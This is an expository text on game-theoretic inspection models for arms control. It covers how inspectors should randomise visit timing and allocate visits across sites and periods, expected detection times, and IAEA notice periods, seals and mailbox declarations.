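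The inspectee will choose whichever option has the higher expected payoff, so the inspector does best by making the two payoffs equal. They are equal at p = g/(2g + b), which is 1/3 when the penalty equals the gain. In that case, the inspectee expects to gain g/3 from either option.

Raising the probability of a visit in the first month from 1/3 to 50% would weaken deterrence, even though 50% is the deterrence threshold for a single visit with this penalty. The inspectee would wait until the second month, and half the time no visit would be left.

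If the inspector commits to its odds in advance, the inspectee complies in the first month. It violates in the second month only if the visit has already taken place, which has a probability of 1/3. Without commitment, the inspectee in Dresher's game also violates in the first month with probability 1/3, which raises the overall probability of a violation to 5/9.

### Twelve months and four visits

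Longer games can be solved in the same way, working backwards from the last month. von Stengel gives a formula that saves the trouble. Write r for the ratio b/g, and C(n,i) for the number of ways to choose i months out of n. With n months and m visits left, the inspector should visit in the coming month with probability

p = s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m)

where s(n, m) = C(n,0)rᵐ + C(n,1)rᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n,m).

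The numbers s(n, m) form a table much like Pascal's triangle, in which each entry is the sum of two entries from the row above, s(n−1, m−1) and s(n−1, m). The first applies after a visit, when one fewer month and one fewer visit remain, and the second applies after a month without a visit. The probability of a visit is the first entry divided by the sum.

For twelve months and four visits, with the penalty equal to the gain, s(12, 4) is 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 794, and s(11, 3) is 232. The inspector should visit in January with a probability of 232/794, or 29%. The probability of a February visit then falls to 24% if the inspector visited in January and rises to 31% if it didn't.

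With four visits a year and a penalty of four times the gain, the probability of a visit in January is only 18%. If detection stopped the violation but carried no penalty, it would be 4/12, or 33%, and the inspector would be equally likely to choose any set of four months. A penalty makes it better to hold visits back for the end of the year. With a single visit, for example, the first eleven months each get the same probability and December gets 1 + r times as much, where r is the ratio of the penalty to the gain. When r is 4, the probability is 1/16 for each month from January to November and 5/16 for December.

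### When the visits run out

If the inspector again commits to its odds, the inspectee complies until the visits run out. The chance that they run out with at least one month left is C(n−1, m)/s(n, m). With four visits a year, this is 330/794, or 42%, if the penalty equals the gain, and about 10% if the penalty is four times the gain.

| Visits in 12 months | January visit, b = g | Visits run out early, b = g | January visit, b = 4g | Visits run out early, b = 4g |
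|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 85% | 6% | 69% |
| 2 | 15% | 70% | 12% | 42% |
| 4 | 29% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| 6 | 41% | 18% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 48% | 4% | 20% | 0.02% |

As the number of visits grows, the probability for January approaches the single-visit threshold, which is 50% in one case and 20% in the other. With few visits it stays lower, because violating in January means giving up the chance of a safe violation later.

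When four visits run out early, the inspectee has an average of 2.4 unguarded months left. The size of the penalty affects how often this happens but not the average length of the gap.

Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that no inspector strategy in this game deters completely, whatever the penalty. But a very heavy penalty makes the problem negligible. When the penalty is 99 times the gain, the chance that four visits run out early is about three in a million.

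Missed violations have the same effect as a lighter penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the solution still holds if (1 − β)b − βg replaces b, provided this is positive, where b is the penalty, g is the gain from a violation, and β is the chance that a visit misses it. If visits miss one violation in five, a penalty of four times the gain counts as three times the gain, and the chance of running out of visits early rises from 10% to 15%.

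### Repeated violations

A state that wants a bomb may take nuclear material in several small thefts, and the last is worth the most because it completes the bomb. Von Stengel extended Dresher's game to any number of violations with different gains. The inspectee keeps its gains from earlier violations, and the game ends when the inspector catches it.

The best visit probabilities are the same for multiple violations as for a single one. This is useful because an inspector that stayed away in March can't know whether the site violated then. To choose the probabilities, the inspector needs only the number of months and visits left and the ratio of penalty to gain. Dresher had solved the game for one violation and for as many violations as possible, but he didn't work out the visit probabilities. Von Stengel thinks that if he had, he would have noticed that they are the same in both cases.

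The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the gain from it. If the last theft were worth far more than the first but carried the same penalty, the best visit probability would depend on how many thefts had already taken place, which the inspector doesn't know.

The inspector's best strategy changes if the inspectee has something to gain every day and can't save it up. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a company with truckloads of toxic waste to get rid of. Each day it can dump one load in the river or pay to dispose of it legally. The inspector can watch the river on only a few days, and the game continues after the company is caught. If there is a load for every day, the inspector should watch each day with the same probability until its visits run out, however many days and visits remain. That probability is the cost of legal disposal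 divided by the cost of being caught dumping, the same threshold as for a single visit.

If the inspector has one visit to use over twenty days and the threshold is 50%, it visits on the first day half the time. Saving the visit has no advantage, because each day brings a new load and the company gains nothing by waiting. Ferguson and Melolidakis think von Stengel's version, which ends with the first detection, models arms control better.

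### Would an inspectee really wait?

Avenhaus and Krieger reject as faulty an argument they have heard from practitioners, that a fixed number of visits is dangerous because the operator could wait for the last one and then violate. Waiting in this way is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games in their book.

They are right about games in which neither side commits. An inspector that expected the site to wait would save its last visit for the final month, so waiting would no longer benefit the site. But an inspector that has committed to published odds can't adjust, and in von Stengel's model with inspector leadership, the inspectee does wait, as the practitioners fear. Commitment still leaves the inspector better off overall.

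Avenhaus and Krieger also compared a fixed number of visits with a random number that has the same average. They proved that the inspectee does equally well against both when there are three or four periods, and conjecture that this holds for any number of periods. However, the inspectee here has to violate once during the year. It can wait for the visits to run out, but if they don't, it must violate anyway, when the risk is high. Ferguson and Melolidakis report a similar result for a smuggler who must act, and who gains nothing from watching the inspector.

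A real site operator is free to comply for the whole year, so it can wait and violate only if the visits run out. Keeping count of the visits helps the operator only because it has this choice.

If the inspectee can't see the visits, a fixed number is enough to deter violations. The inspector chooses the periods to visit at random, with each equally likely. Avenhaus and Krieger's condition is that the share of periods with a visit must exceed the visit probability from the single-visit game. They illustrate this with night watchmen in a museum. A theft and a round of the building each take 15 minutes, so a 12-hour night shift has 48 periods. If the penalty is three times the gain, the watchmen need to make 12 rounds, or one an hour on average. This approach could suit checks that the operator doesn't notice, such as reviewing randomly chosen hours of camera footage, but the operator would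 almost certainly notice inspectors arriving at the site.

### A separate draw every month

To deter an inspectee that keeps track of past visits, the probability of a visit in the coming month must always be at least the threshold, regardless of earlier visits. A separate random draw each month, with the threshold as the probability of a visit, achieves this with the fewest visits on average. A visit in June then does not change the probability of one in July, and the inspectee cannot wait for the visits to run out before committing a violation.

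Suppose visits never miss a violation and each violation takes a month. If the penalty equals the gain, deterrence requires a 50% chance of a visit every month, or an average of six visits a year. That is two more than the fixed four, but a fixed budget of six visits would still run out early 18% of the time. If the penalty is four times the gain, deterrence requires only a 20% chance every month, or an average of 2.4 visits a year. Monthly draws then deter completely with fewer visits than the fixed four, which leave a 10% chance of an unguarded period.

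The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many visits there will be. With a 20% chance of a visit each month, a site gets no visits in 7% of years and five or more in 7%. An inspector with only one site would need to plan for five visits, about twice the average, to have enough in 98% of years.

Random variation in the number of visits matters much less when there are many sites. If each of fifty sites has a 20% chance of a visit each month, the inspector needs an average of 120 visits a year, and a budget of 140 would be enough in about 98% of years. The inspector must also be able to borrow in a year that needs more. If visits have to stop once the budget is used up, inspectees can again count them to work out when no more can come.

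An inspector that wants a constant workload could pick exactly ten of the fifty sites at random each month. Each site then has a 20% chance of a visit every month, and the inspector always makes 120 visits a year. But if one state owns all fifty sites, it knows after the tenth visit that no more will come that month. The inspector should make each month's visits close together, or pick sites more than once in the time a violation takes.

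### Sharing visits among unequal sites

The single-visit condition applies to each site separately. The minimum budget for deterring violations at every site is the sum of the visit probabilities that the sites require, which gives the average number of visits per period.

Suppose a state runs three sites and would lose 90 if the inspector caught it cheating at any of them. A violation is worth 60 to the state at site A, 30 at site B and 10 at site C. Site B is hard to inspect, and visits there miss half of all violations.

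| Site | Gain | Detection probability | Deterrence threshold | Visit probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 30 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 10% | 12.5% |

The minimum budget is 1.125 visits per month, or 13.5 a year. A violation at site B is worth only half as much as one at site A, but B needs as many visits because each visit there is less likely to detect a violation.

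If the inspector divided the same number of visits equally, each site would have a 37.5% chance of a visit. The inspector would visit site C three times as often as necessary, while the state could expect to gain 15 by violating at site A. To deter violations at every site with equal probabilities, the inspector would need 1.5 visits a month, a third more than the minimum.

An inspector with fewer than the minimum number of visits can't deter a state that is free to choose its site, but it can limit the state's gain. The inspector should move visits away from the sites where the state would gain least from a violation until the state's expected gain is the same at every site the inspector still visits.

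| Visits per month | Site A | Site B | Site C | State's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 47.2% | 44.4% | 8.3% | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 30 |

At 0.75 visits a month, the inspector does not need to visit site C, because a violator would gain no more from a violation there, even with no risk of inspection, than from one at A or B that might be caught.

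This rule assumes a single inspectee that will violate at no more than one site. If three separate companies run the sites, the minimum budget is the same, but equalising the gains is a bad way to deal with a shortage of visits. With one visit a month, each company would expect to gain 3.3, so all three would violate. The inspector would do better to visit A and B with a probability of 50% each, which deters both, and leave C unguarded.

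A state might also violate at several sites at once. Suppose it can gain g at each of two sites, and each site has a 50% chance of a visit. If the inspector finds either violation, the state keeps nothing and incurs a single penalty of g. If the inspector chooses whether to visit each site independently, it misses both violations a quarter of the time, and the state loses 0.25g on average. If the inspector visits either both sites on one trip or neither, it misses both violations half the time, and the state gains 0.5g on average. Combined trips reduce travel, but they can remove the deterrence that the same number of separate visits would provide.

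### The cone of deterrence

With a budget above the minimum, the inspector can choose among several plans that deter. In the three-site example, any plan deters if it gives A and B at least 50% each and C at least 12.5%. On a graph with one axis per site, these plans fill a region that widens from a single point, which is the plan that uses exactly the minimum budget. In 1992 the game theorist Marc Kilgour called the set of deterring plans the "cone of deterrence".

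The inspector can sensibly use the spare visits to guard against underestimating the gains from violations. A budget of 1.47 visits a month, giving A a 62.5% chance of a visit, B 66.7% and C 17.9%, would still deter violations even if each were worth 50% more than the inspector estimated.

When the sites or periods are identical, the inspector can choose a good plan without knowing how much the inspectee would gain from a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger show that if the inspectee can't see the visits and there are no false alarms, spreading the visits evenly is an equilibrium strategy whether or not the budget is large enough to deter violations. They call such a strategy robust. The inspector still needs to know the gain and the penalty to decide how many visits to ask for.

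Estimating what each state would gain by cheating is politically awkward, because it amounts to ranking governments by how much the inspector distrusts them. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) seeks a rational basis for dividing inspection effort among the states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by modeling them as players in one large game and deriving the conditions under which all of them are deterred. It defends using a formal, quantified method on the ground that the treaty originally stressed objectivity.

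### Spreading or concentrating the effort

So far a visit has been a fixed unit, but an inspector can also choose how much time and equipment to use at each site. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) studied an inspector who divides effort between two inspectees, where more effort makes detection more likely. They found that the best division depends on the shape of the curve relating effort to detection probability.

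Suppose the inspector has two working days and two sites. If one day at a site has a 60% chance of revealing a violation and two days have an 80% chance, the inspector should spend one day at each site. A violation at either site then has a 60% chance of being detected. If the inspector instead spent both days at one site, chosen by a coin toss, that chance would be only 40%.

Now suppose that inspectors spend most of the first day getting access and setting up equipment, so that one day at a site gives a detection probability of 20% and two days give 80%. Spending both days at a randomly chosen site gives each site a detection probability of 40%, compared with 20% if the inspectors spend one day at each. The inspector should spread its effort when the detection function is concave (each extra day adds less than the one before) and concentrate it at random when the function is convex (each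 extra day adds more).

Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can be very inefficient. In the second example, a treaty clause that entitled the two sites to equal inspection time would halve the chance of detection at both.

### Sixteen stores in Germany

Real allocation problems soon become too large to solve exactly. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) considered Germany's 16 stores for spent nuclear fuel, which were to receive four unannounced inspections a year in total. The number came from a rule that each store should have at least a 20% chance of being inspected during the year. They calculated a chance of 21%, assuming that no store would receive more than three of the four visits and that every way of dividing the visits among the stores within that limit was equally likely.

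Visiting four different stores would raise the chance to 25%, but any store already visited would know it was safe for the rest of the year. Allowing repeat visits lowers the chance by a few percentage points but removes this certainty.

The study describes three ways to allocate the visits. The simplest picks four at random from the 48 combinations of store and date, with three possible dates per store, but it ignores the state's incentives. The second assigns visits to stores at random, with at most two per store, and then plans the dates at each store separately. This treats each operator as an independent player, although the party to the treaty is the state. The third solves the whole game between the inspector and the state. Even with at most two visits per store, the inspector has 193,860 possible plans and the state has 48. Avenhaus and Krieger considered solving a game of this size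 hardly feasible with standard techniques.

They studied a simpler form of the problem in *Distributing inspections in space and time* (2013), in which several identical facilities have regular inspections at the start and end of the year and share some extra ones in between. Their later book notes that when the total number of visits is fixed, the inspector does best to randomize how many each facility receives. An operator that sees only its own visits then can't tell whether another is coming, but a government that hears from all its operators can add up the visits and work out how many are left.

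The 2010 study found no stated justification for the 20% rule. In the single-visit model, 20% is the right figure if the penalty is four times the gain and a visit at any time of year is certain to expose the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger would have preferred first to agree on one ratio of penalty to gain for all EU states and then to derive the number of inspections from it.

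## How soon a violation is caught

In the twelve-month games, a visit could reveal a violation only if both fell in the same month. Many violations last longer than a month. If a state takes plutonium out of a store in January, an inspector who visits in June may notice that it is still missing. For violations like this, the inspector also has to consider how long they go undetected.

An inspector may aim for a short detection time, which makes every day of delay equally bad. This aim suits a violation that earns the violator a little more each day, such as running a factory without its filters. The inspector may instead aim to discover the violation within a critical time. Finding it on the last day is then as good as finding it on the first, but finding it one day later is worthless. This aim suits a violation with a goal to reach, such as building a bomb. A schedule that is ideal for the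 first aim can be useless for the second.

### Conversion times

For nuclear material, the critical time comes from the IAEA's conversion times, its estimates of how long a state would need to make bomb parts from each kind of material. The agency decides how often to inspect using its timeliness goals, which are target detection times. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) sets out both.

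| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with dummy parts, and has finished the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time for moving the material to the plant and for final assembly.

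Cochran finds the estimate for metal reasonable. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the goal for the same material is a month, since a state that started just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts well before the next one. He adds that the IAEA inspected less often than even these goals required, because it lacked resources and member states resisted.

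His other objection is that a discovery within the conversion time may still come too late. The IAEA's staff would have to report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before diplomatic pressure could begin. This suggests subtracting the response time from the critical time. If a state needs three months to convert used fuel and other governments need two months to react, inspectors have only one month to find the violation. They have no time if the material is plutonium metal, which a state can convert in less than two months.

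### Quarterly visits

Suppose inspectors visit a site at the end of March, June and September. Each visit misses an existing violation with probability β, but a thorough check at the end of December always finds it. The inspectee knows the dates.

The worst case for the inspector is a violation that starts at the beginning of January, just after the previous year's check. It is certain to last through the first quarter. It lasts through the second quarter only if the March visit misses it, which has probability β. It lasts through the third only if the March and June visits both miss it, with probability β², and through the fourth only if all three visits do, with probability β³. The expected detection time, in quarters, is therefore

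1 + β + β² + β³

If visits never miss a violation, this is one quarter. If they miss half of all violations, it is 1.875 quarters, or 5.6 months.

The calculation assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation, which is reasonable if the inspectors open a new random sample of containers each time. But if they miss a violation in March because it is in a hidden room, they will probably miss it in June for the same reason. In the extreme case, the three visits either all find it or all miss it. With β = 0.5, the expected detection time then rises to 2.5 quarters, or 7.5 months.

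### Choosing better dates

Evenly spaced visits are not the best plan when visits can miss violations. A violation that starts just after the September visit lasts only three months, no matter how often visits miss violations, because the December check is certain to find it. The inspectee would rather start in January. The inspector can therefore move all its visits earlier, until the inspectee expects the same delay from every starting date.

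Avenhaus and Krieger solved this game for an inspectee who sees each visit and can start a violation right after it. With two visits and a year-end check, the expected detection time is

year/(3 − 2β)

If each visit has a 50% chance of missing a violation, the two visits should take place at the end of March and the end of June, and a violation then lasts six months on average. One that starts in January has a 50% chance of lasting three months, a 25% chance of lasting six and a 25% chance of lasting twelve. One that starts right after the first visit is equally likely to last three months or nine, and one that starts right after the second lasts six, so the average is six months in each case. Two evenly spaced visits, at the end of April and August, would let a January violation last seven months on average.

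For k visits and a year-end check, the formula is

year/(1 + k(1 − β))

Visits should be spaced (1 − β) times this delay apart, with the first coming that long after the start of the year. The results for three visits follow.

| Chance that a visit misses the violation (β) | Longest expected delay, even spacing | Best gap between visits | Expected delay, best dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
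| 0.2 | 3.7 months | 2.8 months | 3.5 months |
| 0.5 | 5.6 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 0.8 | 8.9 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |

Avenhaus and Krieger remark that common sense would lead to the answer for perfect visits, but hardly to the others.

The inspector can announce these dates in advance without losing anything. Choosing them at random around the same averages would not help, because the delay grows in direct proportion to the dates and so depends only on their averages. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that practitioners find this hard to accept, because surprise seems as if it should help.

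In a game that Avenhaus and Canty published in 2005, the inspector chooses the date of each visit only after the previous one. If there are no false alarms, this freedom doesn't change the result. The inspectee gains a fixed amount for every month that the violation lasts. If caught, it keeps these gains but pays a penalty, so it complies if the penalty is larger than the gains it can expect before discovery.

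Suppose the penalty cancels out five months of gains from a violation, and three visits a year each miss half of all violations. If the visits are evenly spaced, a violation that starts in January lasts 5.6 months on average, so the inspectee gains by violating. Moving the same three visits to the best dates shortens the average to 4.8 months, so the inspectee complies.

But the new dates are worse for the second aim. The third visit now takes place in early August, and the inspectee knows that nobody will come again until the end of December. A state that needed three months to convert used fuel could start in August and finish in November. With evenly spaced quarterly visits, it would have had barely enough time.

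### When the inspectee can't see the visits

Surprise shortens the detection time if the inspectee can't tell when a visit has taken place. In 1982 Diamond solved a game of this kind for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. He assumed that the failure comes at the worst possible time, much as a strategic violation would. In Avenhaus and Krieger's version for inspections, the inspectee starts one violation during the year without seeing any visits, and a year-end check always finds it.

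If the inspector makes one visit on a known date, the best date is the middle of the year, and a violation goes undetected for six months. If the inspector picks the date at random, with the best choice of probabilities, the expected time to detection falls to 1/e of a year (e is about 2.718), or about 4.4 months.

To leave the inspectee with no preferred date for starting a violation, the inspector must balance what the inspectee gains and loses by waiting. Suppose the inspectee plans to start at time s, measured as a fraction of the year, and then delays by one day. The violation becomes one day shorter, but if the visit falls on that day, it misses the violation, which then lasts for the rest of the year, or 1 − s. These two effects cancel out on average if the probability of a visit, per year of time, is 1/(1 − s). This is 1 at the start of January and 2 by the middle of the year. Added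 up from January, the probabilities reach 100% when 63% of the year has passed, around 19 August, so the inspector never visits later than this. A violation that starts on that day lasts for the remaining 4.4 months of the year, and every earlier start gives the same average duration.

The inspector can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. For example, if u is 0.5, the inspector visits on 24 May.

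The advantage grows with more visits.

| Visits before the year-end check | Known dates | Random dates, unseen visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |

When the number of visits, k, is large, Diamond showed that the expected delay is very close to year/(2k + 2/3), compared with year/(k + 1) for known dates, so keeping the dates secret nearly halves the delay. An inspectee that knows the dates can start a violation right after a visit and have the whole gap until the next one, while one that doesn't know them will, on average, start about halfway through a gap.

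Surprise is useful because it lets the inspector come earlier in the year, on average, without revealing when it is safe to start a violation. If a visit were equally likely on every day of the year, a violation that started in January would still last six months on average, no better than with a known date.

Diamond's plan also backfires if the inspectee can see the visit. The visit comes an average of 4.4 months into the year, so an inspectee that waited for the inspector to leave would have an average of 7.6 months before the year-end check. It would have only six months if the inspector had announced a mid-year visit. With two visits, a single random number determines both dates, so an inspectee that saw the first visit could work out when to expect the second.

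Missed violations shrink the benefit too. The expected delay is 1/e^(1 − β) of a year with one unseen visit and 1/(2 − β) of a year with one visible visit. If visits miss half of all violations (β = 0.5), the delays are 7.3 and 8 months.

Site operators notice when inspectors arrive, so Diamond's game fits remote surveillance better than ordinary visits. When the operator can see visits, surprise helps little if the inspector only wants a short average detection delay, but it is much more useful when there is a critical time.

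### Visits at random moments

An inspectee that knows the dates of quarterly visits can start a violation right after one visit and finish it before the next, if it takes less than three months. To prevent this, the inspector can visit at random times, at a constant rate of λ per year. A visit is then equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. This is the continuous version of using a separate random draw each month to decide whether to visit.

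Let T be the length of the violation in years, and divide it into n short intervals. The chance that a visit takes place in any one interval and finds the violation is about λ(1 − β)T/n. The chance that this doesn't happen in any of them is (1 − λ(1 − β)T/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λ(1 − β)T) as the intervals become shorter. The probability of catching the violation before it ends is therefore

1 − exp(−λ(1 − β)T)

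With an average of four visits a year, the inspector has a 63% chance of catching a three-month violation if a visit always detects it, and a 39% chance if a visit detects it half the time. For a one-month violation, the chances are 28% and 15%. If the violation leaves traces that inspectors could find afterwards, T includes the time until the traces disappear. If governments need time to respond, T is shorter than the violation.

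Random timing adds little to the average delay before a violation is caught. If the inspector makes an average of λ visits a year and each misses a violation with probability β, the average delay is 1/(λ(1 − β)) years. For four visits a year that never miss, this is three months, the same as with three quarterly visits and a year-end check. If visits miss half of all violations, the delay is six months instead of 5.6, because the random schedule has no year-end check that always succeeds.

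Rearranging the formula gives the number of visits the inspector needs each year. The table assumes that visits miss one violation in five.

| Length of violation | 20% chance of catching it | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 14.5 | 45 | 150 |
| 1 month | 3.3 | 10.4 | 34.5 |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The inspector's chance of catching a violation in time must reach the deterrence threshold, which is 20% if the penalty is four times the gain. At that threshold, one or two visits a year are enough for used reactor fuel with a conversion time of three months, but plutonium metal would need more than one visit a month.

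Visits at random moments are somewhat wasteful, since two may fall in the same month and none in the next. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) studies an inspector who makes a fixed number of visits over the year and must find any violation within the critical time. In one version of the game, the year is divided into periods as long as the critical time, with at most one visit in each, and the inspectee can't use anything it learns during the year. Six perfect visits spread over twelve monthly periods would then catch a violation half the time, while six visits a year at random moments would catch a one-month violation only 39% of the time. But the fixed number has this advantage only as long as the inspectee can't count the visits.

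### More visits or more thorough ones

In the formulas for the best dates and for random moments, the number of visits and their quality appear only as a product, k(1 − β) or λ(1 − β). Four visits that each find 80% of violations give the same detection time as eight that each find 40%. Avenhaus and Krieger point out in their study for the European Commission that an inspector can meet a target for the detection time with a few thorough visits or a larger number of superficial ones.

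In an example from their later book, a store holds 100 sealed items, and a state would have to tamper with three of them to get enough material for a bomb. The inspector wants an expected detection time of 2.9 months. Three visits and a year-end check aren't enough, because even with perfect visits the expected detection time is at least three months. With more visits, the inspector can check fewer items each time.

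| Visits per year | Detection probability needed per visit | Items to check per visit | Items to check per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 63% | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 52% | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 45% | 18 | 126 |

The yearly total falls because the first items in a sample add more to the chance of detection than the later ones, which are more likely to duplicate a discovery the inspector has already made. The inspector has to weigh this saving against the cost of travelling to the site more often. Of these four plans, four visits are cheapest if a trip costs more than checking 20 items, five if it costs as much as checking 8 to 20, six if it costs as much as checking 6 to 8, and seven if it costs less than checking 6.

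This exchange works only if each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation. More visits of the same kind won't uncover a violation hidden where inspectors never search. If half of all violations are hidden in such places, the chance of catching one can't rise above 50%, however often inspectors visit. Inspectors would then do better to change how they search.

Making visits more thorough helps only until each visit finds every violation present. If a state needs only a week to convert plutonium metal, four perfect visits a year at random moments would have about a 7% chance of catching it in time. To improve on that, the inspector would have to visit more often.

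## Announced, short-notice and unannounced visits

The probability that a visit detects a violation, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends in practice on how much warning the inspectee gets. An operator that learns on Monday that inspectors will arrive on Tuesday has a day to stop the violation, remove the evidence or replace it with something harmless.

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish short-notice inspections, which give the operator one to a few days' warning, from unannounced inspections, which give none. Their models treat the two alike, because separating them would require assumptions about what an operator could camouflage during the warning period. Even rough assumptions show how much the length of the warning can matter.

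### How notice changes the detection probability

The IAEA's safeguards glossary divides detection into two steps. The inspector has to look while the evidence still exists and then recognise it. Advance notice of a visit affects the first step.

Let N be the length of the notice and C the concealment time, the time the inspectee needs to hide everything the visit could find. A visit without notice misses the violation with probability β₀. If C is longer than N, the inspectors arrive before the inspectee has finished, and they still miss the violation with probability β₀. If C is shorter than N, the inspectors find nothing.

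The inspectee may not know C exactly, since a truck can break down or an employee can refuse to help. If F(N) is the probability that it finishes in time, the probability of a miss is

β(N) = β₀ + (1 − β₀)F(N)

and the detection probability is (1 − β₀)(1 − F(N)).

In the earlier case, a visit misses one violation in five, the penalty is nine times the gain, and the inspector has to visit with a probability of 12.5%. If a 24-hour warning gives the inspectee an even chance of hiding the violation, the detection probability falls from 80% to 40%, and the inspector has to visit with a probability of 25%. With a separate draw each month, that means an average of three visits a year instead of one and a half.

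The next table assumes that each further day of notice halves the detection probability again.

| Notice | Detection probability | Visit probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 12.5% |
| 2 hours | 76% | 13.2% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 50% |
| 72 hours | 10% | 100% |
| 120 hours | 2.5% | no rate is enough |

Extra visits can't always make up for advance notice. If the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the inspector must visit with a probability of 62.5% to deter it when giving no notice. With 24 hours' notice, the required probability would be 125%, which is impossible.

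The example also assumes that whether the inspectee finishes in time is random. If instead half of all violations are easy to hide within a day and the other half are not, a strategic inspectee will choose an easy one, and the detection probability will fall to zero.

On the other hand, concealment costs money and interrupts the violation, so a visit can help to deter even if it finds nothing. Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 90, and each attempt at concealment costs the inspectee 5. Including the concealment cost lowers the visit probability needed with 24 hours' notice from 25% to 22%.

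Shorter notice does not help inspectors find a violation that the inspectee concealed from the start, for example behind a false wall. The chance of missing such a violation is already included in β₀.

### Not knowing when and not knowing whether

An operator can be uncertain about when inspectors will visit and about whether they will visit at all. If inspectors always come once in March, on a day they keep secret, only the timing is uncertain. If they toss a coin to decide whether to come on 31 March, the operator knows the possible date but not whether a visit will happen.

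Each kind of uncertainty has a weakness on its own. In the first case, the operator can wait for the visit and violate afterwards. In the second, it can violate until 30 March if it can clean up overnight. A random draw every day, with no notice, removes both opportunities.

Once warned, the inspectee knows both that a visit is coming and when. If the violation takes longer to hide than the notice period, the warning comes too late to help, because the inspectee had to decide whether to violate before it knew whether it would be visited. Uncertainty about whether a visit will come is then enough to deter. If the inspectee can hide the violation within the notice period, only uncertainty about when inspectors will arrive deters it.

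A promise of notice also tells the operator something on days without a warning, because nobody can arrive until the notice period has passed. Suppose inspectors visit at random moments, λ times a year on average, and a violation lasts for a time T. The inspectee stops and starts cleaning up as soon as it gets a warning. If C is longer than N, the probability of catching the violation is

1 − exp(−λ(1 − β₀)(T + C − N))

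with all times in years. If C is no longer than N, the probability is zero.

If inspectors visit four times a year without notice, they have a 25.4% chance of discovering a one-month violation that takes three days to clean up. A 24-hour warning lowers this only to 24.7%. But if the violation takes 12 hours to clean up, the same warning lowers the chance from 23.7% to zero.

### Cameras, seals and the mailbox

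An inspector can give notice safely if hiding the violation would itself leave evidence. In a footnote about proposals for Germany's spent-fuel stores, Avenhaus and Krieger explain that the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, instead of coming unannounced, where surveillance covers those 24 hours. The inspectors then review the recordings for undeclared activity.

Seals have a similar effect. An operator can close a cask again within a day but can't easily restore the broken seal. In the formula, a good seal makes C very long.

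Avenhaus and Krieger combine independent checks by multiplying their probabilities of missing a violation. In the example, a visit with 24 hours' notice misses 60% of violations. If camera recordings independently miss one-third, the two together miss 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, the same as a visit without notice. But the checks may not be independent, because an operator that knows where the cameras point can plan the violation and the clean-up around them.

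Plants that make reactor fuel are harder to watch this way, because material moves through them all the time. If an inspector checked such a plant only against its current records, the operator could use the notice period to rewrite them. The IAEA addresses this with mailbox declarations, in which the operator regularly sends operating data, such as each day's receipts, material in process, finished products and shipments, to a secure electronic mailbox. When inspectors arrive at short notice, they compare the plant with declarations the operator made before it knew about the visit.

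Suppose the operator has removed one of 40 drums of uranium. It can declare 40 drums and risk inspectors counting only 39, or it can declare 39 and draw attention to the missing drum. Without the mailbox, it could wait for notice of an inspection and then invent a shipment to explain the missing drum.

The operator might also borrow a drum from another plant for the day of the visit, so that the inspectors count the same drum twice. The IAEA can counter this by inspecting both plants at about the same time, or by making short-notice random inspections that leave the operator little time to borrow a drum.

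Short-notice random inspections at fuel plants are meant to cover all domestic transfers of nuclear material. This works even though inspectors are present for only some transfers, because any batch might be the one they check. Kumakura's *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* describes how inspectors of Japanese low-enriched uranium fuel plants set the number and timing of visits, using a list of inspection opportunities and the length of time each item stays at the plant. Kumakura argues that this method leaves out the deterrent effect of unpredictability, and proposes using an inspector leadership game to adjust the number of visits.

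### Notice periods in law

Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those that pose the greatest risk, including nerve agents, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities. The notice period given below for Schedule 1 plants comes from Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*.

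| Type of visit | Notice |
|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection, plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | at least 24 hours |
| IAEA routine inspection, other material | at least one week |
| IAEA unannounced inspection | none |
| IAEA complementary access | at least 24 hours |
| The same, during another IAEA visit to the site | 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases |
| Chemical plants, Schedule 1 | at least 24 hours |
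| Chemical plants, Schedule 2 | at least 48 hours |
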